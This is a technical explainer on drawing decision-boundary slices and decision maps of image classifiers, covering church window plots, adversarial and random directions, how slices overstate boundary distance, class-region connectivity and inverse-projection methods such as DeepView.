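Shading each position by its margin, the highest logit minus the second highest, shows how close the decision was, which colour alone does not. Probabilities are less useful for shading because they saturate. If only two classes have a realistic chance, a margin of 10 already gives the leading class a probability of 0.99995, so a margin of 20 looks the same. With a linear head, it is better to shade each position by its exact distance to the nearest decision boundary in the full latent space, which can reveal a boundary just outside the plane.

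Two checks catch many programming mistakes. The colour at $(0, 0)$ must match the network's prediction for the original image, and the colour under each altered image must match the network's prediction for that image. If either check fails, the program may have cut the network at the wrong layer or left it in training mode, in which some layers behave randomly.

### The starting point

Most slices start from the embedding of a real example, so at least one point on the plane corresponds to an input. A slice can also start from a class mean or the mean of all embeddings, to show a more typical part of the space.

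Moving the starting point can change which classes appear. *New and simplified manual controls for projection and slice tours* (2022) compares two classifiers of penguin species by moving a slice along the variable for bill depth. At high values, both classifiers' slices contained almost no Gentoo penguins, and their boundaries looked very similar. At low values, a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) predicted all three species, although nearly all the real penguins in that slice were Gentoos. The two classifiers had filled the space without data in very different ways, which a single slice at high bill depth would not have shown.

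### Church window plots

According to Ćiprijanović and colleagues, the horizontal axis of the original church window plot is the direction of an adversarial perturbation, and the vertical axis is perpendicular to it. White marks the correct class, and colours mark the wrong ones. The plot shows whether an attack has reached a thin region of a wrong class or the edge of a large one.

The attack direction often comes from the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of each component, so every pixel changes by the same small amount. This is the most effective choice when the change to each pixel is limited and the loss is roughly linear. It is less suitable for measuring straight-line distance in a latent space. With a linear head whose weights are roughly normally distributed, the sign direction is about 37 degrees from the shortest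 route to the boundary, so the boundary appears about 25% further away than it is. The gradient of the difference between two logits gives the shortest route exactly.

Most variations on church window plots change the second axis. *Controlling Over-generalization and its Effect on Adversarial Examples Generation and Detection* draws four windows for each attack direction, each with a different random perpendicular direction. All four are identical along the horizontal line through the centre, so any difference elsewhere comes from the choice of random direction. *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness* (2019) keeps one axis fixed and uses either random noise or one of three attacks for the other. The boundary was much further away along the random direction than along the attack directions.

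Ford and colleagues dropped the random axis, since their plane passes through a clean image and two misclassified images, one produced by noise and one by an attack. The distances in such a plane can be hard to draw at one scale because they differ so much. In their slice for a CIFAR-10 network, the misclassified image from the attack was 0.159 from the clean image, while the typical noisy image was 2.22 away, about 14 times as far.

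Gradient directions can also be erratic in a deep network, because the gradient may change over a very short distance. In *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore averaged ten samples of the gradient for the horizontal axis and used a random perpendicular direction for the vertical axis. This averaging is unnecessary with a linear head, because the gradient of a logit difference is the same everywhere.

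Ćiprijanović and colleagues used measured perturbations for both axes of their latent-space plots. They placed the embedding of a low-noise galaxy image at the centre. The horizontal axis was the displacement caused by changing one pixel, and the vertical axis was the displacement caused by higher observational noise. They added combinations of small steps in both directions to the central embedding and ran only the last part of the network on the results.

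This plot shows which class region each disturbance leads into and what fraction of the displacement is needed to reach it. The positions of the two altered images correspond to real inputs, but the far corner, $z_0 + p + q$, usually does not, because adding both displacements to $z_0$ in latent space generally gives a different point from the embedding of an image with both kinds of damage.

### Between class means and between examples

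A slice can show what separates two classes if it starts at the mean embedding $\mu_A$ of one class and takes $\mu_B - \mu_A$ as its first direction. It shows where the boundary crosses the line between the means, and whether a third class lies between them. If the network has undergone neural collapse, the weights of the head line up with the class means, so this line is also the shortest route across the boundary. Otherwise the shortest route may point in a different direction. A class mean can also represent its class poorly, because if the class forms two separate clusters, the mean may lie in the empty space between them.

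A plane through three embeddings $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ shows how particular examples relate, for example whether two misclassified images lie in the same region as a correctly classified one. Its origin is $z_0 = z_1$ and its directions are $p = z_2 - z_1$ and $q = z_3 - z_1$. If the head is linear and assigns all three embeddings to the same class, the triangle between them is one solid colour however the network was trained, so the solid colour is not evidence that the class is tightly grouped or robust.

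A slice through a single pair of examples can use the line between them as one axis and a random direction as the other. *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) draws slices like this in input space, between pairs of handwritten digits.

### Principal components

A slice through the mean embedding along the first two principal components shows how the head divides the space in the directions in which the embeddings vary most. The PCA map projects the embeddings onto this same plane, but most of them lie off it, so the colour at a point may differ from the predicted class of an embedding plotted there.

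The difference can be extreme, as in the earlier example of two classes that differ by 4 units along a coordinate that PCA discards. If the classes are the same size and the decision boundary lies halfway between them, the whole PCA plane lies inside the boundary. The two logits are then equal everywhere on the plane, and rounding errors determine the colours.

### The nearest boundary

To show the smallest change that would alter a prediction, the first axis should point to the nearest decision boundary. With a linear head, that direction is $w_j - w_i$, where $i$ is the predicted class and $j$ is the class on the other side of that boundary.

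*Meta Dropout* (2019) uses the same direction to draw a projection of two classes. Each embedding's horizontal position is its component along the unit vector in the direction of $w_1 - w_2$, and t-SNE sets its vertical position. The decision boundary becomes a vertical line, and the plot preserves each embedding's distance from it. Vertical distances are no more reliable than on any other t-SNE map.

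A nonlinear head has no such formula, so a program has to search for the boundary. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues did this in input space for 100 CIFAR-10 test images in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026). Their program looked for the smallest change that altered the prediction, then for the smallest such change perpendicular to the first, and so on. The distance to the boundary grew slowly over the first 50 directions, so a slice along the first two shows only a small part of the nearby boundary.

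They also measured the distance to the boundary in 100 random directions between these axes and drew slices that included the furthest boundary point they found. This distance usually changed smoothly from one axis to the next, but in some cases the boundary was much further away between the axes. Choosing slices by their most extreme point is a good way to check whether the plainer slices are typical.

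### Random directions

Random directions show how the head responds to changes unrelated to the task. In 256 dimensions, two random directions are usually within a few degrees of perpendicular, so Gram–Schmidt barely alters them.

A single-coloured random slice is weak evidence that the boundary is far away. For a linear boundary, Ford and colleagues give an exact relation between its distance and the error rate under random noise:

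$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate, $\mu$ is the error rate, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ causes errors 1% of the time, the boundary is 0.23 away. A typical noisy point in 256 dimensions is 1.6 away, about seven times as far, yet 99% of such points keep their class.

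### Why a linear head gives straight boundaries

Substituting a point on the slice into a linear head gives

$$g_k(z_0 + a\,u + b\,v) = c_k + a\,\alpha_k + b\,\beta_k,$$

where $c_k = g_k(z_0)$, $\alpha_k = w_k \cdot u$ and $\beta_k = w_k \cdot v$. Classes $i$ and $j$ have equal logits where

$$(c_i - c_j) + a\,(\alpha_i - \alpha_j) + b\,(\beta_i - \beta_j) = 0.$$

The difference between two classes' logits is linear in $a$ and $b$ plus a constant, so the logits are equal along a straight line. The classifier predicts class $i$ wherever its logit is at least as high as every other, and this region is a convex polygon, possibly unbounded. Three numbers per class determine the slice, so a program can draw it exactly by cutting the rectangular window along these lines, without a grid.

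In the three-class example, the logits are $2 - a - b$, $1 + a$ and $2b$. The three boundaries are:

- $2a + b = 1$ between classes 1 and 2
- $a + 3b = 2$ between classes 1 and 3
- $2b - a = 1$ between classes 2 and 3

All three lines meet at $(0.2, 0.6)$, where every logit is 1.2. Each boundary stops there because beyond that point the third class has the highest logit. If the window spans $-1$ to $1$ on both axes, the boundaries run from the meeting point to the corners $(1, -1)$, $(-1, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$. Class 1 covers 70% of the window, class 2 covers 20% and class 3 covers 10%.

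Within the plane, the distance from the centre to the line between classes $i$ and $j$ is

$$\frac{|c_i - c_j|}{\sqrt{(\alpha_i - \alpha_j)^2 + (\beta_i - \beta_j)^2}}.$$

The boundary between classes 1 and 2 is $1/\sqrt5 \approx 0.447$ away at its nearest point, $(0.4, 0.2)$. The two line plots show the closest boundary at 0.5 because they only follow the axes, and the shortest route runs between them, about 27 degrees from $u$.

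Even 0.447 may overestimate the distance in the full latent space, where the denominator is $\lVert w_1 - w_2 \rVert$. If that length were 5, the boundary would be 0.2 away, in a direction that leaves the plane.

With three classes, one choice of plane avoids this problem. The predicted class depends only on the differences between logits, which change only along $w_2 - w_1$ and $w_3 - w_1$. If $u$ and $v$ span those directions, moving perpendicular to the plane never changes the prediction. Every embedding can then be projected perpendicularly onto the slice, where it falls on the colour of its predicted class and keeps its distance from every boundary. The simpler galaxy network has three classes and a linear final layer, so it has such a plane, although church window plots along measured perturbations generally use a different one. A linear head with $C$ classes generally needs $C - 1$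 dimensions for this, which is too many to draw for ten classes.

### Heads with hidden layers

If the head contains hidden layers, the boundaries need not be straight and the regions need not be convex. Suppose a head has four hidden ReLU units that compute the positive parts of $a$, $-a$, $b$ and $-b$, which sum to $|a| + |b|$. If class 1 always has a logit of 1 and class 2 has this sum as its logit, the region for class 1 is a diamond around the origin and class 2 is everything outside it. The line segment from $(-2, 0)$ to $(2, 0)$ starts and ends in class 2 but passes through class 1.

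With ReLU units, the boundaries consist of straight segments and can bend wherever a unit switches on or off. SplineCam, which Humayun and colleagues published in 2023, computes these boundaries exactly on a chosen plane. Smooth activation functions can produce curved boundaries, which a fine grid usually shows well enough.

The choice of directions affects how curved a boundary looks. Paiton and colleagues found much stronger curvature within the spaces spanned by their attack directions than within random ones. They measured it in input space, where the whole network acts as the head, but the same could happen with any nonlinear head. A slice along random directions may therefore understate how much the boundary curves along attack directions.

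### Stepping in latent space and blending inputs

There are two ways to move gradually from one image $x_0$ to another image $x_1$. One takes steps between their embeddings, and the other blends the images and encodes each blend:

$$g\big((1-t)\,h(x_0) + t\,h(x_1)\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad g\big(h((1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1)\big).$$

They agree at $t = 0$ and $t = 1$, but usually differ in between because the encoder $h$ is nonlinear.

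Blending two embeddings can give a different point from embedding the blended inputs. Suppose a toy encoder maps a number $x$ to $(\max(x, 0), \max(-x, 0))$. The inputs 2 and $-2$ then have the embeddings $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$. The midpoint of these embeddings is $(1, 1)$, which no input can produce because at least one coordinate is always zero. The midpoint of the inputs is 0, whose embedding is $(0, 0)$.

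A head for this example could use the first coordinate as the logit of class 1, the second as the logit of class 2, and a constant 0.5 as the logit of class 3. On the straight line between the embeddings, one of the first two logits is always at least 1, so the head never predicts class 3. On the blended path, it predicts class 3 whenever $x$ is between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, which is a quarter of the path.

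Stepping through latent space shows how the head divides that space, while blending images shows how the whole network treats mixed images. *Controlling Over-generalization* blended each image towards its nearest neighbour of the same class and recorded which classes the network predicted along the way. Stepping between two embeddings with the same predicted class would be pointless for this test if the head were linear, because its class regions are convex and every point between the embeddings would get the same prediction.

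The same distinction applies to measured perturbations. The point halfway along the noise axis of a church window plot is usually not the embedding of an image with half the noise. To see the real path, one can encode images with a quarter, half and three-quarters of the noise and mark where they land. If they lie far from the axis or far off the plane, the colours along the axis are a poor guide to intermediate noise levels.

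### Stretched and slanted axes

Some slices use $p$ and $q$ directly as axes instead of $u$ and $v$. The page then shows the point $z_0 + a\,p + b\,q$ at $(a, b)$, as if the two displacements were perpendicular and equally long. Its true distance from $z_0$ is

$$\sqrt{a^2 \lVert p \rVert^2 + 2ab\,(p \cdot q) + b^2 \lVert q \rVert^2}.$$

With $p = (3, 4, 0)$ and $q = (7, 1, 12)$, the positions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ look equally far from the centre, but their true distances are 5 and 13.9. The positions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ also look equally far away, but their true distances are 16.4 and 13.

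This change of axes keeps straight lines straight, leaves every colour correct, and preserves midpoints and the share of the window that each class covers. However, it changes angles, and distances in different directions are no longer comparable.

When the two axes of a slice have different scales, the wrong class can look nearest. If the vertical axis of the three-class example is compressed so that four latent units along $v$ take up the same space as one unit along $u$, class 3 seems to begin 0.17 from the centre and class 2 at 0.25. In the latent space, class 2 is nearer, beginning at 0.447, while class 3 begins at 0.632.

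Ćiprijanović and colleagues scaled each axis from $-1$ to $1$ separately for every image, and warned readers not to compare distances between their plots. For example, the wrong region might begin halfway along the horizontal axis in two plots. If that axis is 10 latent units long in the first plot and 40 in the second, the boundary is 5 units away in the first and 20 in the second.

The safest option is to draw the slice in the coordinates of $u$ and $v$, with the same scale on both axes, and mark the altered images where they fall. If one displacement would be too short to see at that scale, separate scaling is reasonable. The caption should then give the lengths of $p$ and $q$ and the angle between them, so that readers can recover the true distances.

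## What a slice leaves out

A slice drawn to scale shows correct distances between points on its plane. It can still make a decision boundary look many times farther from an example than it is, because the shortest route to the boundary usually leaves the plane.

### How much further away the boundary looks

With a linear head, the exact distance and the distance on a slice have the same numerator, the logit gap. They differ only in the divisor, which is the full length of $w_i - w_j$ for the exact distance and the length of its part in the plane for the slice. If $P$ is the perpendicular projection onto the plane, the slice overstates the distance by a factor of

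$$\frac{\lVert w_i - w_j \rVert}{\lVert P(w_i - w_j) \rVert} = \frac{1}{\cos\theta},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w_i - w_j$ and the plane.

This factor is large for a random plane. The squares of the $d$ coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, so each square averages $1/d$. A random plane keeps two coordinates, which leaves a length of about $\sqrt{2/d}$ and an overstatement of about $\sqrt{d/2}$, or a factor of about 11 in 256 dimensions.

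Individual planes vary a lot around this figure. In 256 dimensions the median factor is 13.6, but one random plane in ten has a factor below 7.5 and one in ten has a factor above 35. Suppose a head has two classes and the boundary is 1 unit from the example. If the slice extends 10 units from the centre in every direction, only 28% of random planes will show the boundary, and the other 72% will be one solid colour.

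In general, $m$ random directions out of $d$ keep about $\sqrt{m/d}$ of a vector's length, and measurements that Fawzi and colleagues published in 2017 agree with this rule. They picked the 200 directions in CIFAR-10's 3,072-dimensional input space along which the boundary curves most. Random noise had 0.25 of its length in those directions, and the rule gives 0.255. Adversarial perturbations had 0.60 to 0.64 of their length there, while differences between two images had only about 0.10. A slice of input space through several photographs may therefore be worse than a random one at showing how close the boundary is.

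A slice overstates the distance to some class boundaries more than others, so it can show the wrong class as the nearest. Suppose a galaxy's embedding lies in the spiral region. The logit gap to the merging class is 4 and the weight difference has length 8, so the boundary is 0.5 away. The gap to the elliptical class is 6 and the weight difference has length 6, so that boundary is 1 away. If the projections of these weight differences onto the slice plane have lengths 0.4 and 1.5, the slice shows the merging class at a distance of 4/0.4 = 10 and the elliptical class at 6/1.5 = 4. A window that extends 5 units from the centre would leave out the merging class.

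### Planes that point towards the boundary

If $u$ points along $w_j - w_i$, the whole weight difference lies in the plane and the slice shows the exact distance to class $j$. If $u$ is 30 degrees off this shortest route, the slice overstates the distance by at most 15%, whatever the second axis is. This is why a slice along an attack direction is more informative about robustness than a slice along random directions.

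An axis aimed at one class gives the exact distance to that class but can overstate the distance to others. After neural collapse, the weight differences from class $i$ to any two other classes are at 60 degrees to each other, so an axis aimed at class $j$ overstates the distance to every other class by a factor of at most 2. Aiming the second axis at another class $k$ makes the distance to $k$ exact too, and lowers the limit for the remaining classes to 1.73.

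With a nonlinear head there is no single factor, but the distance on the slice is still an upper limit on the distance to the boundary. Checking a few well-chosen directions separately can miss a boundary that is close to every example. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove this in *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk*, using data on a line segment of length 1 in a plane. The boundary runs at a height of 1 above the segment, except at many narrow dips toward it. If 100 dips reach down to a height of 0.05 and together cover 1% of the segment, moving straight up from 99% of the points reaches the boundary at a distance of 1, and moving along the segment never changes the class. Yet every point is within 0.051 of the boundary, because a dip is always nearby. A plane that contains both directions would show the dips if its grid were fine enough, but two line plots would usually miss them.

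### Patches that join outside the plane

A plane that cuts across a doughnut leaves two separate discs, although the doughnut is in one piece. Two patches of the same colour on a slice may likewise belong to one class region that joins up outside the slice. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space* that two points can be connected in three dimensions but disconnected in a two-dimensional slice. Points within a single patch are always connected in the full space, because a path within the plane is also a path in that space.

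A slice can show two separate patches of one class only if the head is nonlinear or the slice is taken in input space. A linear head's class regions in latent space are convex, so two patches there indicate a programming mistake.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, tested whether class regions in input space are connected. Their program tried the straight line between two inputs with the same predicted class. If the line left the class region, the program moved the midpoint by the smallest change that restored the class, then repeated the procedure on each half. They ran it on 1,000 pairs of each of three kinds:

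- two ordinary images
- an ordinary image and an image from another class, altered to get the same prediction
- an ordinary image and random noise, altered in the same way

For every pair of images from the same class, the program found a path that stayed within that class. The paths were on average only 0.01% longer than the straight line. A path of that length with a single bend strays from the line by just 0.7% of the distance between its ends. In one slice, the straight line between two images crossed four other class regions, but a slightly bent path stayed in the original class. Anyone who saw only that slice would have concluded that the class was split into separate regions.

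These results come from CaffeNet, and three other networks of the time gave similar ones. The program checked closely spaced points along each path, so Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that it could not guarantee that the path stayed in the same class region between those points. The sample could also have missed rare isolated regions, since 1,000 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

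*Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) also reports that the straight line between two inputs of the same class generally crosses a high-loss barrier, but that optimisation can find a simple low-loss path around it.

A slice can also show an island of another class inside a region. In three dimensions, the island might be a cut through a ball, which a loop around it could slip over, or through a pillar, which would trap the loop. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, looked for trapped loops in six ImageNet classifiers. They joined four images with the same predicted class into a loop and tried to fill it with a surface that stayed in that class. They succeeded with all 6,000 loops, at a resolution of about half a grey level per pixel. The simplest surface, a direct blend of the four images,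 worked for 6.5% to 41.5% of the loops, depending on the network. For the rest, the program subdivided the surface and moved some of its points back into the class.

Swaminathan and Akgün also tested their method on an artificial region with a known hole. It correctly left loops unfilled when the hole's radius was at least the chosen resolution, but it missed holes half that size. When they checked two of the finished surfaces more densely, 6 of 8,450 points had the wrong class. For these networks, there is therefore good evidence against large holes, but very small ones remain possible.

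If a path in input space connects two inputs without leaving their class, the encoder maps it to a path between their embeddings, because the encoder is continuous. The head assigns the same class to every point on that new path, so the two embeddings are connected within that class's region at every layer.

### Points that no input produces

Every position on a slice has a colour, but many positions may not be the embedding of any input. If the latent layer ends with a ReLU, no embedding has a negative coordinate. Suppose 100 of the central embedding's 256 coordinates are exactly 0. A step in a random direction keeps all 100 non-negative with probability $2^{-100}$, so the centre is almost certainly the only point on a random plane that an input could produce.

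Slices between real embeddings are less prone to negative coordinates. In a church window plot with the clean image at $z_0$ and displacements $p$ and $q$, the triangle between the clean image and the two altered ones contains only weighted averages of real embeddings, so none of its points has a negative coordinate. Points outside the triangle often do, especially on the far side of $z_0$. Even inside the triangle, a point may not correspond to any input, as with $(1, 1)$ in the earlier toy encoder.

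Points that no input can produce also affect the exact distance formula. For example, if a ReLU outputs the embedding $(1, 0)$ and the boundary is $3z_1 + 4z_2 = 2$, the formula gives a distance of 0.2. The nearest boundary point is $(0.88, -0.16)$, which is impossible because a ReLU cannot output negative values. The nearest boundary point without negative coordinates is $(0.67, 0)$, at a distance of 0.33. The formula therefore gives a lower limit on how far a change to the input must move the embedding to reach the boundary.

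Other points on a slice could occur but are unlike any real data. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) models each class as a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A classifier can be correct everywhere on the surface and still misclassify points just off it, and the more dimensions the surrounding space has, the more directions lead off the surface. If embeddings lay on a ten-dimensional surface in a 256-dimensional latent space, a random plane through one of them would generally not meet the surface anywhere else nearby.

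Marking the part of a slice near real embeddings requires only three numbers for each embedding $z_i$ in a test sample: the two coordinates of its projection onto the plane and its distance from the plane.

$$a_i = (z_i - z_0)\cdot u, \qquad b_i = (z_i - z_0)\cdot v, \qquad h_i = \sqrt{\lVert z_i - z_0 \rVert^2 - a_i^2 - b_i^2}.$$

The distance from a position $(a, b)$ on the slice to that embedding is then

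$$\sqrt{(a - a_i)^2 + (b - b_i)^2 + h_i^2}.$$

A program can take the smallest of these distances at each grid point and fade the colour where it is unusually large. A reasonable cut-off is the 95th percentile of the distances between test embeddings and their nearest neighbours. If there is a ReLU, the program can also outline the area where all coordinates are non-negative. This area is a convex polygon because each coordinate rules out everything on one side of a straight line.

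The bright area will often be small. In the earlier example of scatter in 256 dimensions, two embeddings of one class are typically 22.6 apart. A random plane through one of them typically comes no closer to the other than 22.5, so the bright area may be only a disc around the centre.

The faded area can still matter for security because an attacker's altered image may have an embedding there. One can test whether a point on the slice is reachable by searching for an input whose embedding is close to it, though a failed search is only weak evidence that the point is unreachable.

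### Fifty directions around one hundred images

Paiton and colleagues' search for perpendicular attack directions, introduced in the previous section, also shows how many directions lead to a nearby boundary in input space. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, all of which the networks classified correctly.

The program stopped after 50 directions, or axes, for each image, and every altered image had to have valid pixel values. The search is approximate, so each distance it found is an upper limit on the true distance. To see what happened between the axes, the researchers drew 100 random directions within the space spanned by the first two axes, the first three and so on up to 50, and located the boundary along each direction.

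The table compares ordinary training with adversarial training, in which the network also learns from attacked images. It gives each network's accuracy after a change of a given length along the first or tenth direction. Before any change, accuracy was 95% with ordinary training and 91% with adversarial training.

| Length of change | Ordinary training, direction 1 | Ordinary training, direction 10 | Adversarial training, direction 1 | Adversarial training, direction 10 |
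|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 84% | 86% | 91% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 10% | 80% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65% | 87% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36% | 74% |

With ordinary training, a change of 0.25 along even the 10th direction was enough to make the network misclassify most images. The distance to the decision boundary rose quickly over the first few directions, then more slowly. The changes to the images became noticeable at about the 20th direction with adversarial training, but only beyond the 50th with ordinary training. These results contradict the idea that adversarial examples are isolated points.

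The distances between the axes need more caution. Paiton and colleagues counted a direction only if its boundary point was a valid image. In some spaces, as few as 40% of the sampled directions qualified with ordinary training and 60% with adversarial training. Boundaries beyond the valid range are probably further away on average, so leaving them out may make the nearby boundary look more uniform than it is.

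In curvature measurements on 50 of the images, using ten directions for each, the boundary curved more where it separated an image from its adversarial version than where it separated two test images. Adversarial training flattened both kinds of boundary. The difference between training methods was much clearer within the attack directions than within random ones, so random slices of two networks can look alike even if their boundaries differ near the images.

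The training method affected distance and curvature much more than test accuracy or the choice of network (ResNet-50 or the larger WideResNet-70) did. It also changed which wrong classes lay nearby. Adversarial training made the mix of nearby classes more varied for eight of the ten true classes in the ResNet-50 and for six in the WideResNet-70. Each CIFAR-10 result comes from a single training run, although five runs on handwritten digits gave similar distances.

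Not all of this applies to latent space. A linear head with $C$ classes responds to changes in only $C - 1$ dimensions, so at most nine perpendicular latent directions can change the prediction of a ten-class network. The 50 nearby directions in input space and the curvature must come from the nonlinear encoder.

A latent slice may also fail to show the effect of adversarial training. This training could move the embeddings further from the boundary, or it could make the encoder respond less to small changes in the image. Both would increase the distance to the boundary in input space, but only the first would show on the slice. The search procedure itself can still be used with a nonlinear head.

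### Many slices and one exact number

Drawing more random slices through one example is an inefficient way to find its nearest boundary. In 256 dimensions, even the best of 100 random planes will typically overstate the distance fivefold. It is better to aim one slice at the nearest boundary and repeat this for many examples. Choosing the examples at random or by a rule fixed in advance helps avoid publishing the most striking slice instead of a typical one.

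Nobody can compare hundreds of slices by eye, so a paper should summarise all of them alongside the few it prints. For each slice, a program can record what share of the window the original class covers, how many classes appear and how far away the nearest boundary is. The medians describe a typical example, and the lowest tenth of the distances describes the most fragile ones.

Li and colleagues used a summary of this kind in input space. They counted the class regions along lines between random pairs of training images and averaged the counts, extending an idea they credit to a 2022 paper by Somepalli and colleagues. They trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with various learning rates, batch sizes and weight decays. Within each kind, the average count correlated at 0.98 with the gap between training and test error. Counting regions in two to five dimensions gave correlations between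 0.84 and 0.99 across nine kinds of network.

The patch count is useful for comparing fully trained networks of the same kind. Early in training it was misleading, with a correlation of $-0.53$ at epoch 20 for one network. With a linear head in latent space, the count simply equals the number of classes on the slice, because each class forms at most one patch.

The most useful addition to a single slice is a caption giving the exact distance to the nearest boundary in the full latent space and the class on the other side. For the spiral galaxy in the earlier example, the caption would list the elliptical class at 4 units on the slice and the merging class at 0.5 units in the full latent space, so readers could see that the slice overstates the distance eightfold. For a linear head, the exact distance can be computed in one line of code.

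For a nonlinear head, the exact distance may be impractical to compute. Li and colleagues note that finding the distance in input space is NP-complete, which means no known method can do it quickly for every network. The caption can instead give the shortest distance that a search found, labelled as an upper limit.

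## Colouring a projection with the classifier's decisions

The white space between the coloured dots in an Isomap contains no output from the head, so a line drawn between two clusters is only a guess at the decision boundary. Rodrigues, Hirata and Telea (2018) point out in *Image-based Visualization of Classifier Decision Boundaries* that real boundaries can have complex shapes that a sparse set of points does not reveal.

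Often no line on the map can separate the classes correctly, however many points the map contains. On a PCA map of a 256-dimensional latent space, each position represents a 254-dimensional flat set of latent points. If a linear head has two classes and $w_1 - w_2$ does not lie exactly in the plane of the map, each of these sets contains points of both classes, so no single colour is right for its position. Isomap has a similar problem, because it can place very different latent points at the same position.

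A decision map fills the white space with colour, which requires either extending the labels of nearby dots or choosing one latent point to represent each position.

### Nearest-neighbour colouring

The simplest method colours each position by the most common predicted class among the $k$ nearest points in the projection. Webb, Lei and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Deep Feature Space of a Cell Classification Neural Network*, did this for a network that distinguishes two types of white blood cell. They made a t-SNE map of one layer's activations, coloured it with $k = 3$ and smoothed the resulting boundary. They describe the result as an approximation.

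This method does not evaluate the classifier between the dots. If two embeddings lie at 0 and 10 on a line and the real boundary is at 2, colouring by the nearest dot puts the boundary at 5. Two classifiers that agree on every plotted embedding get identical backgrounds, even if they disagree everywhere else. The colours make it easier to see which class dominates each part of the map, but they add no evidence about the boundary.

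### Sending each pixel back to the latent space

An inverse projection is a function $\psi$ that turns any position on the page into a latent point. A program usually fits it to the plotted points $y_i$ and their embeddings $z_i$ by making

$$\sum_i \lVert \psi(y_i) - z_i \rVert^2$$

as small as possible. It then applies $\psi$ to every pixel $p$, runs the head on the result, and colours the pixel by the predicted class $\hat{k}(\psi(p))$. Most published decision maps send pixels back to the input space and run the whole network, but the procedure is the same.

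A projection has no exact inverse, because it can put several embeddings in one place and no embedding is correct for a blank position. Each method assigns embeddings to blank positions differently: iLAMP uses local linear maps, RBF interpolates smoothly, and NNInv trains a neural network.

Rodrigues and colleagues used iLAMP to map at least five points per pixel back to the data space. They coloured each pixel by the majority predicted class, using a greyer colour where the predictions differed. They compared three classifiers on 2,310 image segments, each with 19 measurements and one of seven labels. The scatterplots looked almost the same, but the decision maps had islands of other classes in different places. All three maps used the same layout of points, so these differences came from the classifiers. Comparing classifiers on the same projection is safer than interpreting the shapes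 in one classifier's map, because those shapes also depend on the inverse projection.

### DeepView

Schulz, Hinder and Hammer (2019), in *DeepView*, change the projection as well, by including the classifier's output in the distances between points. To compare $x$ and $x'$, DeepView places points $p_0, \dots, p_n$ at equal steps along the straight line between them and calculates

$$d(x, x') \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[(1-\lambda)\, d_{JS}\big(f(p_{i-1}), f(p_i)\big) + \lambda\, \lVert p_{i-1} - p_i \rVert\Big].$$

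Here $f$ gives the class probabilities, $\lambda$ is the weight of ordinary distance, and $d_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Schulz and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.65.

Adding up small steps captures changes that comparing only the endpoints would miss. With very fine steps and $\lambda = 0$, a complete switch from certainty in one class to certainty in another adds 1.11. Two images of the same class separated by a strip of another class are then 2.22 apart, even if the classifier assigns them identical probabilities. In a latent space with a linear head, no such strip can separate two embeddings of the same class.

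UMAP then turns these distances into a map, and the inverse is a weighted average:

$$\psi(y) = \frac{\sum_i \big(w_i(y)/\sigma_i\big)\,\theta_i}{\sum_j w_j(y)/\sigma_j}, \qquad w_i(y) = \frac{1}{1 + a\lVert y - y_i \rVert^{2b}}.$$

The program fits the vectors $\theta_i$ so that each plotted point maps back close to its original, and each point has a width $\sigma_i$. Far from all the plotted points, the weights barely depend on $y$, so the outer margins of the map all represent nearly the same point in the original space.

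Schulz and colleagues tested DeepView on 300 CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-20 network. An image's five nearest neighbours on the DeepView map correctly predicted the network's decision 96.3% of the time, compared with 18.3% for UMAP with ordinary distances. DeepView's distances already incorporate the network's decisions, so this result is not evidence that the classes are separate in the data.

Their other test is more informative about the background. They send each dot back through the inverse and check whether the network gives the result the same class as the original image. The two classes agreed for 99.5% of the images used to fit the inverse but only 83.3% of the others, so the background colour was wrong for about one in six new images. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the figures were 98.6% and 95.0%.

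Rodrigues, Espadoto and colleagues (2019), in *Constructing and Visualizing High-Quality Classifier Decision Boundary Maps*, object to using class labels to guide a projection, because the map then no longer shows the actual data space. They were criticising a 2015 forerunner of DeepView, but the objection applies to DeepView too. A projection meant to show that a network's embeddings form clusters should not be guided by the network's decisions.

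### Following a network through training

In *DeepVisualInsight*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) train an autoencoder to learn the projection and its inverse together. The encoder $\phi$ maps embeddings to positions on the page, and the decoder $\psi$ maps positions back to embeddings. They train a separate autoencoder for each stage of the classifier's training, starting from the previous one's weights, so the maps can form an animation.

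The method first looks for points near the decision boundary. It blends two images from different predicted classes and adjusts the mixture until the two highest logits are almost equal. The encoder then learns from a UMAP objective that covers both the ordinary embeddings and these boundary points. For $N$ embeddings with $d$ coordinates, the decoder's error is

$$L_{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{Nd}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{m=1}^{d} (1 + s_{im})^{\beta}\,\big(z_{im} - \psi(\phi(z_i))_m\big)^2,$$

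where $s_{im}$ is the sum of the absolute gradients of the two highest logits with respect to coordinate $m$. Errors therefore count more in coordinates that strongly affect those logits. With a linear head, $s_{im}$ is large even if the two classes have equal weights on a coordinate, in which case that coordinate cannot affect the choice between them.

The full objective is

$$L = L_{\text{UMAP}} + L_{\text{rec}} + 0.3\,L_t,$$

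where $L_t$ penalises changes to the autoencoder's weights between stages, most strongly when the embeddings have kept the same neighbours. A smooth animation is therefore partly a product of the method.

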